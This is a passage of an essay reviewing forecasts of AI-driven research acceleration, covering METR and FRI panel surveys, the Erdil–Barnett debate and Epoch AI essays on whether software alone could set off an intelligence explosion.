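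The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to build a model with the quality of its algorithms. The growth in effective compute from an old model to a new one is how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the new model using algorithms from the old model's time, given about three months to adapt. If the new model used twice as much computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

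Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. To match that growth in a third of the time, the annual growth factor would have to be cubed. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold in each of the six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold in each of the two.

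This is a higher bar than tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Suppose computing power grew fourfold a year and algorithms improved threefold, for combined growth of twelvefold. Combined growth would then have to reach 12³, or 1,728-fold, a year. If computing power still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 432-fold a year, which is about five and a half times the old pace. Both groups in the pilot thought that a large acceleration in computing power was unlikely, and that post-training enhancements, the improvements developers make after a model's main training run, were the most likely to speed up sharply.

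The last period that counts is 2027 and 2028, so the question would resolve as no if an intelligence explosion came in 2030. Progress within the period does not have to be steady. Eighteen months at the old pace followed by six months at ten times that pace would be enough, because they add up to six and a half years of progress.

Because no single benchmark can compare models so far apart in ability, METR asked forecasters to imagine an expert panel judging the models' relative economic value, using benchmarks and other investigations. This brings a little of the dispute about economic effects into a question meant to be about research. METR also found signs in participants' written reasons that some had understood the concepts differently.

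### Agreement on acceleration, disagreement on its effects

| Median forecast in the pilot | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | above 18% | below 0.5% |

The groups differed least in the second row. METR concludes that seeing how AI systems perform on month-long research projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters, whose median more than doubled, while the experts' median rose by half a point. It is odd that the experts' median would change so little, but perhaps many of them already expected such a result or thought it would come too late to affect a two-year period ending before 2029.

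Either group would have learned very little from shorter tasks. Many participants thought RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks that take about a day, was already so close to being solved that a superhuman score would not be news. One participant expected companies to train for the test, even if unintentionally. Another thought the tasks left out novelty and open-ended planning, the skills most likely to speed up research.

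The groups' forecasts diverged again when METR asked them to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The pilot's experts then thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. Their skepticism is coherent if they think progress is limited by computing power for experiments, not by the number of researchers.

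By far the largest gap was over extreme events in society, such as a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The gap remained even when the groups supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both raised their forecasts by similar proportions, but the superforecasters started so low that theirs rose little in absolute terms. If both groups had tripled their forecasts, for example, 18 per cent would have become 54 per cent, and 0.5 per cent would have become 1.5 per cent.

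Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether such an acceleration meant AGI. They doubted that even AGI would change energy use that much, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene. These reasons resemble the speed limits in the normal-technology view.

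A sample of eighteen people is too small to show what experts or superforecasters in general believe, and METR calls some of the medians fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The difference between 8 per cent and 20 per cent could easily be due to the choice of participants. The difference over extreme events is harder to explain that way, since it was much larger and held for all four events.

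The acceleration question is still open. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Two years at twice the old rate would give four years of progress, and the pilot's question requires six. But the last period that counts has not yet begun, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human research teams during 2027. They belong to the AI Futures Project and so are a party to the dispute.

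### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed leading AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists since the summer of 2025. It puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers the first three survey waves, reports that most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. It attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. So even if debate had brought all the experts to the same best guess, roughly half of the variation would have remained.

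The fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, covered AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed the questions around the claim that AI-driven improvements in AI will cause an explosion of capabilities. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports similar median forecasts from the two groups.

| Wave 4 median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
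|---|---|---|
| Capacity of very large data centres at the end of 2030 (36 gigawatts in 2024) | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
| Year by which there is an even chance that three companies with at most five employees are worth $10 billion each | 2032 | 2033 |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with up to one year of experience, end of 2040 (7% at the time) | 7.8% | 10% |

The question closest to AI research was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60 per cent by 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent, the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. The test set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved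 one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was a large improvement over any one of those models but a smaller improvement over their combined results.

The other questions asked about likely side effects of an intelligence explosion. If AI systems take over research, companies should need fewer people for a given amount of progress, so FRI asked how much leading AI companies would be worth per employee. The median expert expected the figure to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. This growth of about 5 per cent a year is hard to reconcile with AI replacing most researchers within a decade. The range for 2026 alone was wide by comparison, with the median expert giving a 25 per cent chance of $13 million or less and a 25 per cent chance of $21 million or more.

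The forecasters' written reasons show that people with opposite beliefs can give similar numbers. Two people can both forecast 90 gigawatts, for example, even if one expects a crash and the other expects automated research. Some forecasters attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others thought better AI agents would let companies raise their revenue enormously without hiring more people. On junior jobs, one panelist thought companies could combine outside contractors with AI tools and focus their own hiring on mid-level staff, while others pointed to the general state of the economy.

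### Changing forecasts in 2026

Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI would be by 2040. Panelists used the writer Nate Silver's ten-point scale for comparing technologies, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months, though 74 per cent of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

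By then the superforecasters no longer had longer timelines than the experts. Asked when an AI system would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median expert 2030. Both groups forecast a task length of about three and a half hours for the end of 2026, up from one and a half when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

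FRI also asked for the chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median was 80 per cent for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming that it happened, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption the dates would be later, because of the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen this century. Multiplying 80 per cent by 50 per cent gives the median expert only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, although medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

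In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) returned to the link between speed and harm by asking panelists to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts for two scenarios.

| AI-related catastrophe | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
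|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Participants in the 2023 collaboration had disagreed about whether explosive growth would raise or lower the risk. In Wave 9, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises it because policy and society have less time to adapt. Slow adaptation, a central idea of the normal-technology view, thus becomes a reason for concern. But the two scenarios differ in AI's abilities as well as its speed of progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical work. The fivefold difference in later risk may therefore come from what AI can do by 2030 rather than how suddenly it gained those abilities.

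For smaller disasters, superforecasters gave a median 70 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent among experts.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the result on four measures of AI progress.

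| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
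| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer on all four results. They gave each result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. That overstates the experts' advantage, because all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to be wrong on all four.

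Even a large advantage on these questions would not show who was right about extinction, because a person can correctly predict that AI systems will score better on tests and still be wrong about whether they will seek power or whether people will be able to stop them. FRI found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks. However, the accuracy scores also cover subjects such as energy and weapons, so this result does not rule out that people who understood AI progress in particular had better views of AI risk.

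Across all the subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Forecasters who expected faster progress were more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, experts by more than superforecasters. For example, experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

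Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the existing trend. Because these rules succeeded, the tournament offers little evidence about anyone's ability to predict a break in the trend. An intelligence explosion would by definition be such a break, so the rules' success is not an argument against one.

Later results have mostly repeated the pattern. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by himself and others on the LEAP panel and elsewhere. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in combined revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd finds that experts did better than superforecasters but still underestimated the pace, and that only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic.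 He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. People on both sides of the wider dispute can say these results fit their view, since both expected the economy to lag.

One exception is SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs. Epoch AI reports that forecasters overestimated progress on it during 2025, expecting scores of around 90 per cent when the best systems ended the year nearer 80. Mathematics is another exception, because the skeptics seem to have forecast it better than the concerned camp did. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The LEAP experts had given only a 60 per cent chance that it would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. In the 2023 collaboration, the skeptics had thought such a breakthrough by 2030 twice as likely as the concerned camp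 did.

### Measurement without replies

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can build a track record on AGI itself. It cites an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which machine learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress on benchmarks. LEAP's superforecasters shifted their forecasts in 2026, which suggests that they learn from such misses, if slowly.

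A panel is well suited to recording this kind of change because its organizers can ask the same people the same question nine months later. A debate between two well-known people would not have shown that superforecasters had come to expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at an earlier date than experts did.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a question about scenarios for AI progress by 2030. FRI had presented the answers as probabilities of rapid progress, but the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone could be certain that most panelists would choose a slower scenario and still expect a third of them to choose "rapid". FRI corrected its description but maintained that the main findings stood. It preferred this question because it could eventually score the answers, which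 might not have been possible if it had asked directly for the probability of rapid progress.

The more serious limitation is that panelists seldom have to answer one another. A forecaster who thinks data centres are a bubble and one who thinks they are the start of automated research can both submit 90 gigawatts, explain their reasoning in writing and move on to the next question. Nobody asks the first how much revenue would change their mind, or the second what they would conclude from a crash. Similarly, in the pilot, superforecasters cited physical barriers to a sudden change in energy use, while experts thought AGI could overcome them. METR wanted to investigate that disagreement further before running a larger survey.

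A study of biological risk suggests that new evidence and shared forecasts might help narrow disagreement. Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models helped novices with molecular biology laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk converged into a notably narrower range after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Because they saw both at once, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

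## Debates among Epoch AI researchers

In March 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked at Epoch AI, spent about four hours answering each other, which LEAP panelists seldom have to do. Epoch AI tracks trends such as the growth of computing power and the pace of algorithmic improvement. It released the recording on 28 March on its podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, under a title about whether AGI is three years or three decades away.

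Erdil and Barnett had the same data, reasoned with the same economic models and wrote essays together, yet their timelines differed by a factor of about three. Some of the usual explanations for disagreement, such as ignorance of machine learning, don't apply to them. Barnett thought Erdil expected the slowest progress of anyone at Epoch AI, and placed himself at or near the other extreme.

### Two medians

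Erdil and Barnett first discussed when American or world output would grow by more than 5 per cent a year, roughly double the American rate at the time, for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett, the more optimistic of the two, was still a moderate by the standards of explosion proponents. He remarked that someone with timelines a third as long as his would roughly share the view of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

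Barnett forecast economic growth of 30 per cent a year separately from the AI capabilities that could produce it. Even if AI matched humans at everything and was affordable to run, he was only 70 to 80 per cent sure that such growth would follow. At 75 per cent, the AI must be about two-thirds likely to have arrived before the growth reaches even odds (0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5). His median date was therefore later for the growth, at 20 years or slightly more, than for the capabilities, at 10 to 15 years or perhaps less. Taken alone, his growth forecast makes his views look closer to Erdil's than they were.

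Although Erdil's median date was later, he gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade, and thought the breakthrough more likely in the next five years than in any later five-year period. Both men expected computing power to grow very fast until about 2030 and then more slowly, because the economy could not keep funding it. But Erdil thought the fast growth would probably end before AI reached that level, so his forecast had a long tail of later dates.

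### Chess and flat-pack furniture

Erdil's main argument starts from Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that tasks everyone can do are often very difficult to automate, while tasks people find hard are often easy to automate. The usual explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement, whereas people have done algebra for only a few thousand. Erdil added a point he did not think Moravec had stated, that if nearly all humans are about equally good at something, evolution has probably optimised it, and AI will take longer to reach human level.

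Barnett's contrasting case was chess, where programs needed a roughly 100,000-fold gain from computing power and software progress to get from the level of a medium club player to that of a world champion. But the brains of club players and champions hardly differ in size or energy use. Nobody would expect a 100,000-fold difference between the best and worst humans in something evolution has strongly optimised, such as how much food a body needs to survive. The wide range in chess ability suggests that evolution never optimised people for it. As an example of the opposite, Barnett gave assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do and robots could not.

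The argument also explains why people misjudge AI progress. Employers test applicants for abilities that vary a lot among humans, and people admire mathematicians because they are rare. Barnett and Erdil agreed that this draws attention to the wrong abilities, since most jobs depend on things that almost everyone can do.

However, it is weak as a forecast. It may help to rank tasks by difficulty, but it gives no way to get from "harder than chess" to "35 years". Erdil himself called it a tendency with counterexamples. Fluent conversation is an awkward counterexample, because nearly everyone can hold a conversation and AI systems learned to do so before they could reliably do tasks that look much harder.

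### Mathematics improved faster than agency

Erdil's more direct evidence was the uneven progress of the previous five years. In mathematics and competitive programming, AI systems had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in the world. He saw no similar progress in agency, by which he meant carrying out a plan, noticing when it has failed and changing it. Anthropic's Claude had recently needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although it had been trained on countless walkthroughs and could have given a human player instructions. When AI systems took a wrong door in such games, they often concluded that the game was broken.

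Barnett had noticed the same gap when he asked Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, to do routine tasks on his computer. It got stuck in loops on web pages, even though a language model could probably have explained how to navigate them. He thought the main problem was coherence over long periods, because most jobs require remembering weeks or months of context.

Erdil disagreed, and cited two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who tests the limits of language models. In one, a folder contains numbered files, one of which holds a password. Opening a file costs a dollar. The instructions say that if a file is empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. In the other puzzle, the password is worth three dollars and is in one of ten files, chosen at random. Finding it takes five or six attempts on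 average, so the best choice is not to play. Even reasoning models opened files at random in both puzzles. Neither puzzle needs a long memory, so better memory alone would not help models solve them.

Barnett expected AI systems to solve this class of puzzle within a few years. He said people kept proposing tests that exposed some basic failing, and AI kept passing them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores rose from little better than chance to better than those of graduate students within about a year. Erdil replied that the puzzles did not seem to run out, because AI systems solved the old ones and then failed at new ones that were no harder for a human. He did not know how to predict from this when no such puzzles would be left.

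### How many breakthroughs remain

Barnett tried to extrapolate anyway. AI had mastered games such as Go in the late 2010s and natural language in the early 2020s, and was now mastering mathematics and reasoning. If only three or four such areas were left, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. He suggested that the next area would be agency, then perhaps multimodality (handling images, sound and other inputs together) or robotics.

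Erdil answered with the same history but measured it in computing power. Those three areas had required about nine orders of magnitude of growth, or three each. He expected a little more than three further orders of magnitude by 2030, enough for one more breakthrough, and then a slowdown. He guessed that the breakthrough would be something other than agency. He also thought that the list of missing abilities tends to grow, because people notice a bottleneck only after AI has overcome the previous one. For example, AI systems had become good at answering the common-sense questions that the AI scientist Yann LeCun once posed about what happens to objects when somebody moves them, but the economy had not been transformed.

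Barnett objected that the abilities might be worth a great deal together but little separately, in which case small economic effects so far would be weak evidence of how many were missing. Erdil had used those effects as a reason to expect many more missing abilities, but he conceded that one can't simply extrapolate them.

Barnett suggested that the remaining difference was largely about transfer learning, or how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Erdil thought it more than 80 per cent likely that a trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) showing how to make and follow plans could fix agency in existing models. But nobody had such data or knew what it would cost to produce. Barnett proposed recording people at work to give AI systems a start, then improving them through practice by reinforcing successful attempts. Erdil agreed that this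 was probably the most promising route.

Erdil and Barnett disagreed about how much of what models learned in training would transfer to other tasks. Erdil thought reasoning models mostly pieced together facts they already knew. He had never seen one propose an original mathematical definition that a mathematician found interesting, even though it knew far more mathematics than any person. If training in solving problems did not produce this closely related skill, he saw little reason to expect it to produce common sense. Barnett said he agreed with every limitation on the list but still expected developers to fix them. He had been surprised that language models could hold complex conversations unlike anything in their training data, and he came to expect more transfer in general as a result.

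### "Update all the way"

Barnett's sharpest challenge was about Erdil's record of forecasts. He said that if new evidence keeps shortening a person's timeline, they can predict the next change and should make it now. One of the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration had reasoned the same way. Erdil had told Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra in 2023 that AI able to do any remote job was about 40 years away, and he now said 30.

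Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to show a bias. Before he knew much about AI, he might have put growth of 30 per cent a year 200 years away, while Barnett's early guess had been the late 21st century. They could both have responded correctly to the same evidence and still disagree because they had started so far apart. Nor had all the evidence moved him in the same direction, since GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just released, was larger and less impressive than he had expected.

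The reply is reasonable, since a few changes in one direction do not prove a bias and two people need not agree after a few years of evidence. But it does little to defend the starting points, and by the end both men thought that their different prior expectations explained part of the disagreement.

They also relied on different evidence. Erdil gave the most weight to AI companies' revenue, which had grown faster than he expected. He considered revenue more objective and more relevant than mathematics scores. Someone who gives little weight to benchmarks will naturally change their mind less in a year of rapid benchmark progress. Neither man changed his median during the conversation.

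### Ordinary work, not a country of geniuses

Erdil and Barnett nevertheless agreed about how AI would change the world. Both doubted that its main value would come from the "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase Amodei had popularised for a large population of AI systems that would speed up science. Erdil compared such a population to an army with ten Napoleons. The Duke of Wellington supposedly said that Napoleon's presence was worth 40,000 soldiers, but ten Napoleons would not be worth 400,000, because an army that already has one soon runs short of other things. Extra researchers would likewise run short of experiments and data. Researchers in 2010, for example, could hardly have worked out just by thinking that the transformer, the design behind current language models, would beat the alternatives.

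Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes an economic argument for the claim in its title. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research and development contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research roughly the same, together about a fifth of the total. Around half came from capital investment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. On this argument, a company with AI that could do any job would earn most of its money outside research.

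They also expected research to be one of the last jobs that AI takes over completely. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone, and just one of those six was among the five most important. The other eight involved equipment, toxic materials, tissue samples or the direction of long projects. They argued that by the time AI could do all this, it could already do most ordinary jobs. That seems right for medicine, but it is a poor guide to AI research, which is the focus of the dispute about an intelligence explosion and takes place almost entirely on computers.

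This position reverses the order of events in *AI 2027*, where AI takes over AI research before unemployment has risen much. Erdil and Barnett expected several disruptive waves of automation to affect large numbers of workers before science accelerated greatly. They called this a "general automation explosion". They also expected millions of separate AI agents working for different businesses, and thought it odd to build forecasts around the goals of a single superintelligence.

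They were no closer to the normal-technology view. They shared its emphasis on infrastructure, and Erdil pointed out that a light bulb was useless in 1870 because homes had no electricity. But they thought economic growth might eventually reach ten times its present rate or more. Barnett took seriously an argument that wages could fall below the level needed to survive, in which case people would live on investments, public money or charity. Even by 2030, Erdil expected AI to make output about 5 per cent higher than it would otherwise be. The economist Daron Acemoglu's widely cited estimate was about half a per cent over ten years. Erdil thought Acemoglu wrongly assumed that AI would improve only slightly in that time.

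In 2025 Erdil, Barnett and their colleague Tamay Besiroglu left to found Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents can practise office jobs. Erdil and Barnett had discussed a similar remedy for missing data in their debate. The move shows that they took their argument seriously, but it also gave them a financial interest in broad automation. Soon afterwards, in an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu rejected an intelligence explosion but expected an economy that doubles every year or two, or annual growth of 40 to 100 per cent.

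### The written dispute about a software-only explosion

Epoch AI's researchers published essays debating whether better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. Many of these essays appeared in the newsletter Gradient Updates. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) explains that the newsletter's authors speak for themselves, so contradictions between the essays do not necessarily reflect changes in the organisation's position.

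In an early contribution, *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about their own work and found that they considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most nevertheless predicted that AI able to pass the existing engineering tests would significantly speed up AI research. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* that it funded the interviews because researchers' predictions differed so much.

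Erdil and Barnett's essay on broad automation took the skeptical side. Earlier Epoch AI estimates had put the chance of a software-only explosion at about even if researchers' effort was the only input. Erdil and Barnett argued that research also needs data from experiments, which require computing power. The outcome then depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. No good estimate existed for AI research, so they used 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

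A simple calculation shows how restrictive that number is. Let *K* be computing power for experiments and *L* the labour of human or AI researchers, with equal weights and both starting at 1. In the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.7, research output is

*F* = (½*K*^(−3/7) + ½*L*^(−3/7))^(−7/3)

If *L* becomes infinite while *K* stays at 1, the second term vanishes and *F* approaches 2^(7/3), or about 5. Unlimited AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would therefore do about five times as much research, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. With an elasticity of 1 or more, research output has no such limit. Erdil and Barnett concluded that people should treat an explosion as unlikely, and that one would end before software became ten times as efficient. They admitted that their evidence was poor. It is also strange to model a laboratory as a factory, because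 better software can reduce the compute that experiments need.

A little later, evidence from AI itself supported the same conclusion. In a guest post, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025), Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab asked whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. He reported that the improvements that help large models most tend to need the most computing power to find and validate. If this holds generally, a million AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would keep finding the less valuable ideas.

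### Why two Epoch researchers asked for experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill then argued in another Epoch AI essay that neither side had good enough evidence. They used two methods to estimate the returns parameter *r*, which must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The first used the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges were wide enough to include values below 1.

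They based the other estimate on OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. Its computing budget had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software had become about three times as efficient each year. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third. In continuous growth rates, this gives

*r* ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

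which is almost exactly at the threshold. The calculation leaves out ideas that OpenAI took from universities and other companies. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise *r*.

All these figures are still based on the assumption that computing power for experiments grows along with labour. If it stays fixed and extra labour can partly make up for it, only labour's one-third share of the weight counts, so every estimate of *r* falls by a factor of three, to below 1. An earlier paper by Whitfill and a co-author had shown how much depends on the assumed size of experiments. Its data suggest that researchers and computing power can substitute for each other if small experiments are enough, but that each is almost useless without the other if experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

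Ho and Whitfill also distrusted the model behind *r*. Economists designed it for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but in an intelligence explosion research effort would grow by orders of magnitude. In the model, an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, although some experiments take months and some ideas depend on earlier ones. The model also counts researchers without accounting for how much more the more intelligent ones contribute, and even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably achieve very little.

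They thought that theory and existing statistics had little more to offer, and proposed three kinds of experiment:

- Train models with different algorithms and different data under controlled conditions, to find out how much software progress really comes from better data. If most of it does, an explosion driven by algorithms alone looks less likely.
- Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Researchers with small budgets who did nearly as well would be evidence that computing power is not a serious bottleneck.
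- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones.

The randomised budgets would be the most informative, because in ordinary data the best researchers tend to work where there is the most computing power, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced the results. The drawback of large-scale tests of algorithms is that hardly anyone outside the leading companies can afford them. Ho and Whitfill did not expect experiments to settle the question, and they did not say in advance what result would change a proponent's or a skeptic's mind.

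Epoch AI's later work has mostly been measurement and modelling. Josephson's research on scale is relevant to the third proposal, but it came before the essay. The publications Epoch AI listed in autumn 2026 include no randomised trial of computing budgets. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI had automated each, from 0 to 5. Repeated ratings could show which parts of research remain slow, though they depend on the raters' judgement. A July newsletter discussed how far research can be done in parallel, the problem Ho and Whitfill had found in the standard model.

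Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls very rapid improvement after the automation of AI research "actually quite plausible", or at least not clearly prevented by known bottlenecks. Sixteen months earlier, Erdil and Barnett had called a software-only explosion unlikely. They had left Epoch AI by the time the newer essay appeared, so the shift more likely reflects a change of writers than anyone being persuaded. The newer essay moves the disagreement to what happens after AI improves rapidly. It proposes estimating, one technology at a time, how long a given number of expert-level AI systems would need to build something such as molecular nanotechnology or a self-replicating space probe. A fast intelligence explosion could still change the physical world slowly if the engineering is hard enough.

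### What the agents of 2026 can do

Erdil had said he would change his mind if he saw a clear and rapid trend on a test of agency that he trusted, or if AI systems suddenly became good at Pokémon games, especially unfamiliar ones with no walkthrough to learn from. Success at unfamiliar games would have shifted his view more than the growth in revenue had.

Something close to both has since happened. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. He gives about 30 seconds for 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for early 2026. The systems behind the first three figures already existed when Erdil said he could see no trend, and their task length had grown eight- to tenfold a year. Erdil might answer that METR's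 tasks are mostly software tasks, which suit AI unusually well.

The result for games is harder to dismiss. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, also listed Pokémon among the new model's demonstrations. Erdil had guessed that the next big breakthrough would probably not be agency, and on this evidence he was wrong. Barnett's expectation that the simple failures would disappear within a few years looks much more accurate.

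Progress in computer use has been less complete. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, at roughly 40 minutes per task. That is much better than Operator, which got stuck in endless loops, but few employers would keep an assistant who failed at more than a quarter of routine jobs. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Erdil's distinction between passing tests and being useful therefore still matters, even though results on the tests he chose have gone against him.

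Erdil and Barnett both predicted that AI would automate ordinary jobs before research, and whether they were right is still undecided. Clark writes that AI has already automated much of the coding in AI research, a major component of the work, which is not the order they expected. But their claim was about automating research completely, and when David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked in October 2026 whether AI could do that, they answered "not yet". The same month, another Epoch AI article estimated that the chips companies are installing could run more AI agents than the United States has workers, so if broad automation is slow to arrive, a shortage of computing power will probably not be the reason.

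## The 2025 debates over limits on the speed of AI

Erdil thought AI systems were bad at carrying out plans because nobody had the right data to train them on. Narayanan makes a similar argument but expects the shortage to last, since much of the data can only come from people using AI for real work. In 2025 he and Kapoor defended this view against several proponents of an intelligence explosion.

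### The speed limit

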